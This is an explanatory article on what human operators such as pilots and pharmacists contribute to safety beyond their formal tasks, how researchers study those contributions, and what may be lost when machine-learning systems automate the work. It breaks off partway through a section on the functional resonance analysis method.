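# What human operators contribute to safety, and how to measure what is lost when a machine-learning system takes over

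## What does an operator do for safety besides the task itself?

Operators do more for safety than their job descriptions mention. A pilot tells the next crew that a gauge sticks, or a nurse thinks a dose looks odd and asks about it. Engineers have spent decades automating tasks in work where mistakes can kill, such as flying aircraft, running chemical plants and dispensing drugs. Machine-learning systems, which learn a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules, have extended this to tasks that call for judgement, like reading a scan or checking a prescription. The usual argument for automating a task is that the machine does it as well as the person or better. That comparison can be sound and still leave out what the person did for safety besides the task.

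An operator is the person who does or supervises work that a machine may take over, such as a pilot, pharmacist, radiologist or driver. A safety contribution is anything the operator does that prevents, catches or limits harm, whether or not it is in the job description.

### Tasks, functions and barriers

In a hypothetical hospital, a pharmacist checks every prescription and a nurse checks it again at the bedside. The pharmacist's task is to check the prescription, and the function of that task is to keep harmful doses from reaching patients. Several tasks can serve the same function, as these two checks do. Someone can also complete a task correctly while the function fails, for instance if a dose was appropriate when the doctor prescribed it but the patient's kidneys have since got worse.

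People easily lose sight of this distinction. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), a report by ten American psychologists on the future of air traffic control, warned that people discussing such a system tend to get absorbed in its equipment and procedures and confuse these with the problems they were meant to solve.

The hypothetical pharmacist also served the function, and contributed to safety, in ways that the task description "check this prescription" doesn't cover. The pharmacist phoned the doctor when an order made no sense, left notes for the nurse, and noticed that one ward kept making the same mistake.

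Safety engineers usually describe protection in terms of barriers, which are steps, devices or people that can stop an error before it causes harm. The invented hospital has two barriers between a bad prescription and the patient. Barriers differ in strength, and Leveson's *Safety-III* ranks defences in order of preference, using the hospital tubing that carries drugs, oxygen and food as an example. The best defence is to eliminate the hazard with connectors that physically won't fit the wrong tube. The next best is to make misconnections rarer through policies and practices, and the third is to give staff a way to detect and reverse a misconnection before it causes serious harm. Human checks rank below elimination because they make errors less likely to get through, but not impossible. Hospitals still need these checks because no connector can rule out a wrong dose.

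A safety margin is the spare protection between normal operation and harm: a second barrier, time to react, fuel in reserve. Operators build up margins and use them, often without mentioning it. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), a NASA study of what pilots and controllers do for safety, recommends that researchers look for the behaviours that build such margins and keep them from degrading. The difficulty is that a margin can shrink on an ordinary day without causing harm. If the nurse's bedside check became careless, patients would be unharmed as long as the pharmacist caught every error.

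### Work as imagined and work as done

Job descriptions miss some of what operators contribute, partly because they describe the job as procedures set it out (work as imagined) rather than as people carry it out (work as done). Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, argue that in health care the two can't coincide. Some publicly funded health systems technically have over 2,000 policies in operation, and staff who applied all of them continuously would bring the system to a halt. An emergency doctor who read and followed every page of a fifty-page asthma guideline for each asthma patient would have almost no time left to treat anyone. So people adjust how they work, and on this account those adjustments are a large part of why the work succeeds.

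Regulators mostly see an imagined version of the work. In *Managing Future Challenges for Safety*, Laroche, Bieder and Villena-López distinguish the safety that high-risk industries demonstrate to society, based on control and compliance, from the practices that keep operations safe, some of which are not in any procedure.

Many large airports publish arrival routes that set the height, path and speed at which aircraft should descend. Holbrook's co-author Stewart and other researchers compared these routes with the tracks of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports. Only 12.4% of the flights complied fully, which meant staying within 300 feet of each height restriction and within a mile of the centreline. Published procedures are therefore a poor guide to what crews do. Holbrook and colleagues point out that the tracks don't show why crews deviated. Some may have been avoiding storms,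 which passengers would want them to do, but we can't tell from the tracks how much of the deviation helps.

### Two ways of looking at safety

How much people know about these adjustments depends on what they count as evidence about safety. The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel named two approaches in a 2013 paper, according to Safety+Health's *Safety I and Safety II*. In Safety-I, safety means that as few things as possible go wrong. Its practitioners study accidents to find the causes, then remove them or add barriers. In Safety-II, safety means that as many things as possible go right, so its practitioners study ordinary work and how people make it succeed. If a procedure fails once in 10,000 times, Safety-I practitioners study the failure, and Safety-II practitioners also study the other 9,999 cases.

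Analyses of aviation accidents implicate human error in up to 80% of cases, and Holbrook and colleagues note that people have used this figure to argue for reducing or removing the human role through automation. But the figure covers only accidents that happened, so it would be the same whether crews had prevented ten other accidents for each one recorded or none. Without a count of the accidents people prevent, nobody can tell from accident records whether removing the human role would make flying safer.

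Accident records are also slow to reflect changes in safety. The same study cites an estimate that, where one operation in ten million ends in a fatal accident, the effect of a safety measure can take up to six years to show in the statistics. Presumably the loss of an operator's contribution to safety could go undetected for about as long.

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks Hollnagel has drawn the contrast badly. She argues that no industry has ever taken a purely reactive approach to safety; hospitals, for example, sterilise instruments without waiting for an infection. She also finds "things going right" too vague to work with, since it could cover patients enjoying their meals, or a chemical plant meeting its daily quota while poisoning the surrounding land. And she distrusts learning from success, because a long run without accidents tends to make people confident that their current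 way of working is safe, when it may be safe only under the conditions met so far.

Her complaint about vagueness seems right, so anyone listing safety contributions should name the harm that each one prevents. A pharmacist's call that stops a double dose would count, but a friendly chat with the ward wouldn't. Her objections don't undermine the most important claim here, that operators prevent harm in ways accident reports don't record. She herself says that in standard safety engineering, designers keep people in systems even where they could automate, because people have advantages over full automation. Hollnagel and colleagues want to combine the two views, and the NASA team calls them complementary.

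### Six types of contribution, and the limits that come with them

To look for contributions one needs some idea of what kinds there are. The NASA team borrowed a framework, the Resilience Analysis Grid, that names four abilities: to anticipate, to monitor, to respond and to learn. For work that a machine may take over it helps to cut a little finer. "Respond" covers both changing a plan and rescuing a situation that has already gone bad. Telling other people has no heading of its own in the grid, and the NASA team, which concentrated on individuals and left teams aside, had less need of one. That gives six types:

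- Anticipating: preparing for trouble before there is any sign of it. A driver slows down near a school at closing time.
- Noticing: seeing that something is off, including things nobody asked the operator to look for. A radiologist checking for a broken rib sees a shadow on the lung.
- Adapting or refusing: changing the procedure to fit the case, or declining a bad instruction. US aviation law provides for this, since a pilot in an emergency that needs immediate action may break any of the flight rules as far as the emergency requires.
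- Recovering: stopping an error that is already under way, or limiting the harm. A nurse halts an infusion when the patient reacts to it.
- Informing others: passing on what someone else needs in order to act safely, as with the invented pharmacist's notes to the nurse.
- Learning: drawing the right lesson from what has happened and working differently afterwards. Once the pharmacist has spotted a ward's repeated mistake, the pharmacist knows where to look.

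One act can belong to several types. The pharmacist's phone call to the doctor involves noticing and informing. It also involves refusing if the pharmacist won't release the drug until the doctor answers.

Operators also get tired, have lapses, work slowly and treat similar cases differently, and automation can remedy much of this. According to the 1951 report, a person needs more than 0.1 seconds to begin moving a control in response to a signal, even under ideal conditions. In one experiment it cites, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in the air, then uncovered their eyes and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin the movement when they could see only their instruments, and 1.35 seconds when they could see the ground. Machines make fewer errors in routine work, whereas people who watch a quiet system for hours get bored and inattentive,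 and sometimes fall asleep. Fitts and his co-authors concluded that machines should generally monitor people, rather than the reverse, though the chairman of the committee that commissioned the work noted in his foreword that readers might dispute this.

Inconsistency is the difficult one of these limits. Hollnagel and colleagues hold that good and bad outcomes both come from people varying what they do from case to case. If so, a pharmacist who treats two similar prescriptions differently may be having a lapse, or may know something about one of the patients. A machine that treats both prescriptions alike prevents such lapses but also loses the benefit of that knowledge.

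### Dividing the work by a list

Designers have long had a tool for deciding who should do what. The 1951 report contained a list of eleven statements comparing people with the machines of the day, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint in full. In slightly shortened form it runs:

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
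|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part when it matters | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
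| Reasoning inductively, from particular cases to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Later writers nicknamed the Fitts list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". A designer who followed it literally would automate everything in the machine column and leave the rest to people. Fitts and his colleagues were more cautious, and wrote that nobody could foresee what future machines would do. Some of the human column is indeed out of date, because it includes inductive reasoning, and machine learning is a way of getting computers to reason inductively.

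Designers later developed finer schemes, which set several levels of automation between fully manual and fully automatic, or passed tasks back and forth between person and machine as the workload changed. Fitts' list stayed in use longer than most of them. A 1997 review found that it was still the most widely used technique for dividing work between people and machines, and *Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025) still tests the idea, on a physical task that a person and a robot share.

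It has still had harsh critics, including Fitts, who in 1962 called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, reject the approach of asking who does what, because automation changes what people do and they have to adapt their skills and routines around it. They argue that designers should instead ask how people and machines can work together. *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) likewise calls for methods that go beyond "who does what" and take cooperation into account.

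De Winter and Dodou defend the list because it is simple, gives a definite answer where its rivals offer only things to consider, and describes fairly well what designers hand over to machines. They also credit the 1951 report with foreseeing that pilots who rely on an autopilot may lose their skill at flying by hand. Their defence is reasonable if the list is used to predict what designers will automate. But the list may not warn designers of what they lose by automating, because, as de Winter and Dodou acknowledge, it does not model the connections between functions.

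Many safety contributions fall into that gap. Checking a dose against a limit is repetitive, so it goes in the machine's column, probably correctly. But the pharmacist phoned the doctor because of something in a prescription the pharmacist was reading anyway, and recognised the ward's repeated mistake after reading many of its prescriptions. Nobody had assigned these as tasks, so nobody would have entered them in either column. Leveson makes the related point that poor analysis of samples in hospital laboratories can harm patients, but the harm that is hardest to prevent comes from flawed communication between laboratory and doctor, which even perfect analysis would not fix.

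### The classifier arrives

Suppose the invented hospital now installs a classifier, a machine-learning program that clears most prescriptions without a pharmacist's review and sends the rest to a pharmacist. The hospital assumes that the pharmacist corrects every error in the prescriptions sent on. The nurse still checks at the bedside. This is partial automation, in which a machine does part of the job and people do the rest. Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that the part left to people tends to be whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate.

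When the classifier clears routine prescriptions and sends only the doubtful ones to a pharmacist, no pharmacist reads the cleared ones, so no pharmacist phones the doctor about them or leaves the nurse a note. This is true even though every prescription is still checked and the division of work is sensible by the standard of Fitts's list. The pharmacist still sees some prescriptions from every ward, but only those the classifier flags as doubtful. If a ward keeps making a mistake that the classifier doesn't detect, the pharmacist who used to spot the pattern never sees those prescriptions.

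## What do pilots contribute to safety, and how is it known?

Researchers have studied what people contribute to safety more directly in aviation than in any other field. Flight recorders log what crews do on routine flights as well as on those that go wrong, pilots and controllers are used to filing reports, and investigators publish detailed accounts of accidents. Regulators also need the evidence, because manufacturers want permission for airliners to fly with fewer pilots at the controls.

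### The argument from human error

Holbrook and colleagues discuss a 2016 Uber paper on city air taxis in their NASA assessment. Uber proposed to measure safety by injuries, accidents and deaths, and to improve it by finding the root causes of past crashes. Because pilot error was a leading cause of deaths, the company concluded that operators would want to reach "full autonomy as quickly as possible".

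Holbrook and colleagues reply that this assumes pilots make flying less safe overall. They compare the gap in the accident files to a problem from the Second World War. Planners wanted to put armour where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes, until Abraham Wald pointed out that aircraft hit elsewhere hadn't come back, so the planners' data left them out. Accident files have the opposite gap, because they leave out the flights that went well.

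One figure that might fill the gap comes from a 2013 report by a working group on flight-deck automation, which found that 20% of flights have a malfunction that the crew must deal with. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the magazine of the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, gives a calculation that NASA researchers based on this figure. Between 2007 and 2016, about 629,000 jet flights succeeded for each one that ended in an accident. If crews handled a malfunction on a fifth of those flights, they intervened about 126,000 times per accident. The researchers' published result is that pilots intervened more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed. Dividing 126,000 by 80%, the usual figure for the share of accidents that involve human error, gives that number.

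That ratio compares unlike things. It counts every malfunction a crew handled as an intervention, though many were presumably not very dangerous. It counts errors only when they ended in an accident, which leaves out all the mistakes that a colleague or a warning system caught.

The number is more useful as a break-even point. Suppose that replacing pilots with machines would prevent every accident to which human error contributes and cause no new kinds of accident. Flying would still become more dangerous if, without a crew, more than one in 157,000 of those malfunctions ended in an accident. That threshold is low, but nobody knows the true fraction, and it can't be calculated from the 20% figure. The fraction would also fall as designers built machines that could handle the common malfunctions.

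### What NASA learned from ordinary flights

Holbrook and colleagues looked for this missing evidence first in interviews and then in recorder data. They interviewed 21 airline pilots at a US airport during breaks between flights. They asked each pilot to describe a specific unplanned or unexpected event from routine flying, so that the pilots would talk about their own experience rather than how the job is supposed to go. The researchers then coded the transcripts line by line.

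Some pilots described reporting a bird strike over the shared radio frequency. This took effort and did nothing for their own flight, but the crew behind could act on the report, and controllers could warn other pilots and airport staff. Several pilots regarded such help as part of the job, although they were often helping a competitor. An automated aircraft would send such a report only if its designers had thought to include that function.

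The team sorted what it heard into 17 strategies under the four abilities of the Resilience Analysis Grid. These are some of them:

| Ability | Strategy | What people reported doing |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Predict when a procedure won't fit the situation | Expecting that a published arrival route won't work today |
| Anticipate | Compare fuel, time and workload with what the flight will need | Finding ways to "buy time" before it runs short |
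| Monitor | Watch for signs of a change from normal | Noticing that the controls feel different |
| Monitor | Watch for signs that the plan needs to change | Listening for stress or inexperience in a crew's voices |
| Respond | Hold off when acting on too little information could make things worse | Keeping to the current plan until more is known |
| Respond | Adjust the plan to accommodate others | Changing speed to suit another aircraft |
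| Learn | Help other people to learn | Teaching a less experienced colleague |

Much of this depends on personal experience. The team found no system that collects it, so pilots share what they learn mainly by word of mouth.

The researchers also interviewed 12 air traffic controllers, who had an average of 33 years' experience, and gave them a questionnaire. Ten of the 12 said they showed "resilient performance", meaning that they adjusted their work to keep operations going, at least once in every session at their position. Controllers work several sessions in a shift. Nine said they made traffic decisions that no policy or procedure spelled out at least once a week, and seven of those nine said they did so at least once a day. These answers need some caution because the controllers had just sat through a presentation on resilience and its four abilities, so the researchers were asking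 them to recognise in themselves something they had heard was valuable.

The controllers' comments on incident reports are more persuasive. All of them had filed such reports, and none had concentrated on what they had done well. They regarded adapting to disturbances as "what they get paid to do", and thought colleagues would report a success only if it was extraordinary, such as talking a novice pilot down through cloud. The forms also focus on problems. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from crews and controllers, had 14 categories for the type of anomaly and 17 for the main problem, but only four for what the controller did about it. When the researchers asked for more, the controllers suggested 16, including correcting a pilot who had repeated an instruction wrongly. A search of these reports for human contributions to safety would therefore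 find few, however many there had been.

Interviews depend on memory, and Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that people reconstruct events when they recall them. So the team looked for two of the strategies in flight-recorder data.

In one analysis, researchers used 500 flights that had been too fast at 1,000 feet on the approach, which airlines track as a sign of an unstable approach, and 500 that had not. They trained a machine-learning model to estimate, from moment to moment, how likely a flight was to end up too fast, then searched the second group for flights where the estimate rose and fell again. On one flight, the crew had selected a higher speed than is usual at that point. When they reduced it, the nose came up slightly, the aircraft slowed and the estimated risk dropped sharply. On another, the crew brought a rapid descent under control. Both crews seem to have dealt with a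 problem before it became an event the airline would have flagged.

The researchers point out, though, that the recorder doesn't show why either aircraft was in that state. If a crew had started slowing down too late, they were correcting their own mistake, and a machine that never made the mistake wouldn't need the correction. The researchers also describe only these two flights and don't estimate how common such corrections are.

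The other analysis covered 980 departures from Barcelona. Before take-off, crews must move the rudder, ailerons and elevators through their full range to check that they work, but can choose when. In 48.8% of departures, they did this at one right-angle turn, onto the taxiway beside the runway, and no crew did it before starting to taxi. The researchers suggest that crews choose this turn because they can see the runway and the queue from there and have little navigating left to do. This explanation is plausible and, if correct, means that crews fit the check around their workload, but it isn't evidence that doing so made any flight safer.

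The finding that only 12.4% of arrivals fully matched the published height and path also needs to be interpreted carefully. Later work by Holbrook's group looked at deviations from these routes in reports that pilots and controllers filed with the reporting system, and found that more than 40% were intentional. But controllers started many of the deviations, to keep aircraft apart or because the runway had changed, so a crew that left the published route was often following instructions. People also choose what to report, so the 40% figure may not hold for unreported deviations.

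NASA researchers have since tried surveys, which are cheaper than interviews and could reach far more pilots. *The Contribution of Pilots to Resilience in Normal Operations. Part II* (Billman, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024) presents preliminary results from two groups of airline pilots, of 25 and 65, who answered questions about passenger or cargo flights they had made. Relatively few of the flights had gone exactly as planned, and pilots routinely anticipated changes and adapted to them. These results agree with the 2019 interviews, but both rely on pilots' own accounts.

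### Fourteen accidents that could have been worse

It's hard to say what would have happened without pilots' everyday adjustments, but the stakes are clearer in a serious emergency. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a University of Michigan study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), analysed 14 accidents in which the researchers judged that the crew had prevented a worse outcome. They looked for actions that went beyond routine flying and simply following checklists. Some crews had adapted a known rule to the circumstances, and others had worked out a solution where no rule existed.

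Qantas flight 32 is a good example of adapting. In 2010 an engine on this Airbus A380 burst about four minutes after take-off from Singapore, and the aircraft's monitoring system presented the crew with procedures for more than 50 failures. The second officer went into the cabin and saw fuel leaking from the left wing. The crew discussed the fuel procedures before carrying them out, and decided to stop moving fuel between the wings because they couldn't be sure the system was intact. In the terms of the previous section, they noticed a hazard and refused a bad instruction from a machine.

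In July 1989, the tail engine of United flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart at 37,000 feet, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had considered losing all three so unlikely that nobody had written a procedure for the crew to follow or adapt.

The crew first tried to shut down the broken engine, but its throttle and fuel lever had jammed, so they cut off the fuel with a valve meant for fires. The aircraft was turning right and descending even though they held the controls hard over to the left. The captain reduced power on the left engine to stop the aircraft from rolling over, and the crew found that they could steer roughly by running the two remaining engines at different power. The nose also kept rising and falling in slow cycles, and the crew learned to add power as it dropped and reduce power as it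 rose. Engineers at the airline's maintenance base had no solution.

Denny Fitch, who assessed other pilots for the airline, was travelling as a passenger and offered to help. He had read about a Japanese airliner that crashed in 1985 after losing its hydraulics, wondered whether anyone could fly such an aircraft on its throttles alone, and practised it in a simulator. The captain gave him the throttles. Because the aircraft tended to turn right, the crew flew a series of right-hand turns down to Sioux City, Iowa. About 100 feet above the ground the right wing dropped, and the aircraft hit the ground, broke up and burned. Around 185 of the 296 people on board survived.

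This case is unusually strong evidence because investigators had other DC-10 pilots repeat the flight in a simulator, and these pilots couldn't control the pitching with any precision. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the damaged aircraft could not have been landed successfully on a runway, that crews could not be trained for the manoeuvre, and that this crew had far exceeded reasonable expectations. The crew was also lucky. It was a clear afternoon over flat farmland, and the emergency services in Sioux City were changing shifts, so twice the usual staff were available. Captain Al Haynes ranked luck as the most important factor.

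The crash also shows how the usual practice of counting causes can hide what a crew contributes. The NTSB's probable cause was that inspectors at the airline's engine workshop had missed a fatigue crack, after the airline gave too little thought to human limitations in inspection. An analyst counting causes would record that human failure but not the crew's contribution. Engineers could probably write software to fly an aircraft using only its throttles, but they would first have to think of the failure that made it necessary. Before July 1989 nobody responsible for the DC-10 had taken that failure seriously, whereas Fitch had, because he was curious about an earlier accident.

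Sometimes the aircraft's own automation causes the danger. On Qantas flight 72 in 2008, one of three units that supply air data sent false readings, and a flaw in the flight-control software turned them into a command to dive. The aircraft pitched down twice, losing 650 feet and then 400, and the pilots recovered it each time. Twelve people suffered serious injuries. Sarter and colleagues expect that pilots will still be needed to handle hidden software faults like this one, hidden structural faults, and failures that set off more alarms than anyone can sort through.

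### The errors on the other side

Sarter and colleagues chose the accidents largely from an FAA database of lessons learned and from ALPA's airmanship awards, which go to crews who avert disaster. They wanted cases with good outcomes and state that they left the crews' errors out of the analysis. This is a reasonable way to collect examples of what pilots can do, but it can't show how often pilots help or whether they help more than they harm.

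Some of the errors were serious. On American Airlines flight 1400, the NTSB found that the crew had prolonged an engine fire by interrupting an emergency checklist to do nonessential tasks. The crew of Air Transat flight 236 are famous for gliding an Airbus without engine power for 19 minutes to an airfield in the Azores, but they had earlier pumped fuel to the leaking side, where it was lost.

Choosing by outcome also makes it hard to tell why some crews succeed. Sarter and colleagues found good communication, calmness and persistence in many of the 14 accidents, but there may have been calm, persistent crews who died and so were never candidates for the list. They try to get round this by comparing five accidents in which aircraft lost all engine power:

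| Flight | Height when power failed | Pilots on the flight deck | Communication within the crew | Communication with air traffic control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACA 110 | 16,500 ft | 3 | Good | Good | 1 of 45 injured |
| Air Transat 236 | 39,000 and 33,000 ft | 2 | Good | Good | 18 of 306 injured |
| SAS 751 | About 3,000 ft | 3 | Good | Good | 92 of 129 injured |
| Tuninter 1153 | 23,000 and 22,000 ft | 2 | Good | Poor | 16 of 39 died |
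| TransAsia 235 | About 1,500 ft | 2, and an observer | Insufficient | Delayed | 43 of 58 died |

They conclude that good communication and staying calm distinguish the first three flights from the last two, but the table gives this only modest support. They rate communication within the Tuninter crew as good, and blame the controller's English for the trouble with air traffic control. One of the Tuninter pilots began praying after the engines failed, which they count as panic, but it is hard to know whether that changed anything. The flights also differed in height, aircraft type and distance to a runway, and five flights are too few to separate these influences.

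TransAsia 235 doesn't quite belong with the others, because only one engine had a fault. An automatic system turned that engine's propeller blades edge-on, so that it stopped producing thrust, and the crew then shut down the good engine by mistake. This is the most informative row in the table on whether people make flying safer, because the fault was manageable until the pilots' mistake made it fatal.

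Pilots also cause accidents in more ordinary ways. Flight Safety Foundation quotes an NTSB report on a captain who, when an approach went wrong, handed over control at low altitude instead of climbing away to try again. The board noted that pilots often fail to abandon approaches that no longer meet the criteria for continuing. The adaptability that NASA's interviewees described is a liability here, because the crew adapts to a bad approach when the rule is to abandon it.

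Leveson similarly worries that learning from success leads people to trust a way of working because it hasn't failed yet. A crew that recovers from a fast approach a hundred times may conclude that fast approaches are fine. Researchers who then collected "what goes right" from that crew would record a bad habit as a skill.

Holbrook and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They criticise existing lists of good behaviour for confusing what people did with how things turned out. Rejecting a take-off, for instance, is sometimes safer than continuing and sometimes not. They want researchers to separate behaviour that supports safety from behaviour that merely came before a good result. They also argue that watching ordinary work can show where a habit stops working. Samu and Kiernan (2025), in *Advancing Aviation Safety Through In-Time Safety Management*, add that accidents have become too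 rare to teach much, with the fatal accident rate falling from five or six per million flights in the 1970s to about 0.5 in recent years. They would supplement accident investigation with data from routine flights.

This is a good answer to the charge that studying success breeds complacency, because an airline that monitors normal flights can spot a risky habit before it kills anyone. It doesn't fully answer Leveson, though, because somebody must already have an idea of the hazard to recognise the habit as risky, and that idea comes from the engineering analysis she defends. Most of the fall in the accident rate also came while the industry was learning mainly from failures.

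### One pilot or two?

The practical dispute is more about removing the second pilot than about removing pilots altogether. Sarter and colleagues say the second pilot shares the workload, helps in emergencies and watches the instruments and surroundings. For example, when an engine failed during the climb on Southwest flight 1380 in 2018, debris broke a cabin window and the aircraft rolled 41 degrees to the left. The first officer, who was flying, levelled the wings within 11 seconds of the explosion. The captain then took over the flying, while the first officer handled the radio, looked at a map and recommended landing at Philadelphia.

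In half of the 14 accidents, more than two pilots helped, including four on United 232 and five on Qantas 32. This suggests that even two people can have too much to do, but airlines don't currently staff flights for such emergencies, so these cases don't show how many pilots are enough.

Pilots also have to spot hazards that the equipment doesn't report. In ALPA's *Austin Encounter Highlights Two Pilots Flight Deck* (2023), FedEx pilot Bradeen describes an approach to Austin with another aircraft ahead. The collision-warning system is inhibited at low altitude so that aircraft on the taxiways don't set it off, so seeing threats on the runway was "primarily up to the pilots looking outside", he said. Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB chair, credited the two crew members with preventing a disaster. Neither account shows that one pilot alone would have missed the danger, and the union that published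 them campaigns against smaller crews.

Researchers had two-pilot crews handle abnormal situations in a simulator, sometimes sitting together and sometimes with the first officer in a separate room, able to talk to the captain but not see them. Sarter and colleagues report that performance and workload hardly differed, though the separated pilots were less sure who was doing what and preferred to fly together. A second pilot on the ground might therefore provide much of the benefit of one in the cockpit, at least if that pilot is attending to only one flight. The experiment didn't test how a captain would manage alone.

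The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has looked at that question more directly. Manufacturers had proposed letting one pilot fly during cruise while the other sleeps, and EASA commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots fly together throughout, as they do today. A companion study considered flights with a single pilot from take-off to landing. It drew on published research and on the smaller commercial flights that already operate this way. A consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre did the work. EASA's *eMCO-SiPO* lists pilot fatigue, boredom and the duration of sleep inertia among the topics studied. Sleep inertia is the grogginess after waking, which would matter if the resting pilot had to take over quickly.

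The final report, published in June 2025, concluded that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits and within the limits of the research, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the risks that today's technology couldn't adequately reduce: incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking between pilots. Having two pilots for take-off and landing and only one in cruise didn't solve the problem.

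The researchers asked whether anyone could show equal safety, and found that nobody yet can. This doesn't prove that one pilot is less safe, but the distinction matters less in practice than it might seem, because those who want the change must prove their case. Uber's argument, by contrast, started from the pilot's errors and would have left others to show that the pilot was worth keeping.

EASA paused its work towards rules for smaller crews, though in July 2025 AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* reported that Airbus was expected to continue its research. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, flight decks will need systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups before EASA reconsiders. A second pilot already does much of this just by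 being present, such as noticing that a colleague has fallen ill.

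## How do you list an operator's capabilities and limits before automating?

Before automating a job, someone has to find out what the operator does in practice and where the operator falls short. For example, a second pilot may notice that the captain has fallen ill, but no checklist assigns that task, so a designer who worked from the checklists wouldn't learn that removing the second pilot removes this safeguard. Human-factors specialists, who study how people work with equipment, have several methods for identifying what operators do, and each reveals things that the others miss.

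Ideally, designers would finish the list before design begins. But according to *Software and Computers* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, they can seldom divide the work between people and machines that early, because some functions need more study and others have to be carried out by people and machines together. One of the article's requirements for human-centred systems is that designers should not design out operators' implicit skills and knowledge. Designers can only meet this requirement if they know what those skills are, so it makes sense to draw up a first list early and correct it once there is a prototype to try.

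### Breaking the job into tasks

In hierarchical task analysis, the analyst breaks the operator's goal into subtasks, then breaks those down further. A common rule is to stop when the probability of a failure, multiplied by the severity of its consequences, is low enough to accept. At each level, the analyst also writes a plan that gives the order of the subtasks and the conditions for doing them.

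For the invented hospital pharmacist, the top-level goal might be to release only prescriptions that are safe for the patient.

1. Read the order.
2. Look up the patient's allergies, weight and kidney function.
3. Compare the dose with the limit.
4. Check the drug against the patient's other drugs.
5. Settle any doubt with the doctor.
6. Release the order.

In this plan, the operator does steps 1 to 4 in order. If nothing is doubtful, the operator then does step 6. Otherwise, the operator does step 5, then step 6 if the doctor's answer settles the matter.

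This is a good way to find the routine steps and the information each one needs. A developer can then mark which steps the machine will do. But much of the pharmacist's expertise lies in judging which orders are "doubtful", and the analyst can break that judgment down only if the pharmacist can explain what makes an order doubtful.

The analysis also leaves out whatever doesn't serve the stated goal. Noticing that one ward keeps making the same mistake isn't part of releasing any single prescription, so it isn't in the list above. It would be if the analyst had started from the task's function, which is to keep harmful doses from reaching patients. The list therefore depends heavily on the goal, which the analyst chooses before learning anything about the job.

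### Asking experts about real cases

Two interview methods are used to capture expertise that a task analysis leaves out. In the critical decision method, an expert recalls a difficult incident they handled themselves. The interviewer establishes the order of events, then goes back over each decision and asks what the expert saw, what they expected to happen and what else they considered. Asking what a beginner would have done also helps. In the knowledge audit, the interviewer asks for shorter examples under headings that describe what experts tend to be good at.

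The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) combines an incident review with a knowledge audit in a 90-minute interview for people who design automation. A full incident review can take an hour, so the guide shortens it to a few questions that begin "Tell me about a time when". The last 60 minutes are for its version of the knowledge audit, which has seven headings: past and future, big picture, anomalies, noticing, self-monitoring, improvising and job smarts.

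Some of the questions suit a safety inventory well. Under anomalies, the interviewer asks what subtle signs of trouble people learn to notice. Under self-monitoring, experts say which part of their job they would be most uneasy to see a newcomer take over. Under job smarts, they say what local knowledge the automation would need and what they would not want a robot colleague to do.

Interview answers can be very specific. One person interviewed about an army planning tool wanted staff to be able to override its analysis because a dry creek bed on a route may be impassable after three days of rain. A task analysis would probably have recorded this step only as "choose a route".

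McDermott and colleagues wrote their guide to help people and machines work together, so it needs adapting if it is used to find out what automation would remove. They say interviewers who are short of time can drop the questions about difficult incidents. For a safety inventory, I expect it would work better to keep those questions and cut others, since unwritten contributions are most likely to come up in real incidents.

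They also advise interviewers to reassure experts that the automation won't replace them. If the employer plans to cut jobs, that promise is false, and experts who suspect this have reason to exaggerate what they do or keep quiet about shortcuts.

They recommend interviewing at least three to five experts for each role, and preferably more, so that one or two people's experience doesn't skew the results. Even with more experts, interviews depend on memory, as NASA's interviews with pilots did. Experts can't report cues they use unconsciously, and they may not think of a problem as an incident if they fixed it in ten seconds.

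### Watching ordinary work

An observer who sits with the operator for whole shifts, including nights and busy days, can pick up some of what people forget to mention. The observer writes down how the work differs from the task analysis, such as whom the operator phones, what they look up without being asked and which steps they skip. Each difference could be a shortcut, a workaround or a safety contribution.

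The observer should ask about these differences soon afterwards, because an action doesn't reveal the reason for it, as NASA's researchers found with the control checks at Barcelona.

People may work more carefully than usual while someone is watching, but the larger problem with observation is that it is likely to miss rare events. Suppose operators need to make a particular contribution in one shift out of 200, at random. An observer who watches 20 shifts has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰) of seeing it, and would need to watch about 600 shifts to have a 95% chance. Interviews are better for finding rare events, since an expert with ten years in the job may remember several.

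### Following variation through the work

The functional resonance analysis method, or FRAM, comes from Erik Hollnagel, who also named Safety-I and Safety-II. A FRAM analyst describes the work as a set of functions, meaning activities that have to happen for the work to succeed, and describes each by six aspects:

| Aspect | What it covers | The invented pharmacist's check |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it works on | A new order |
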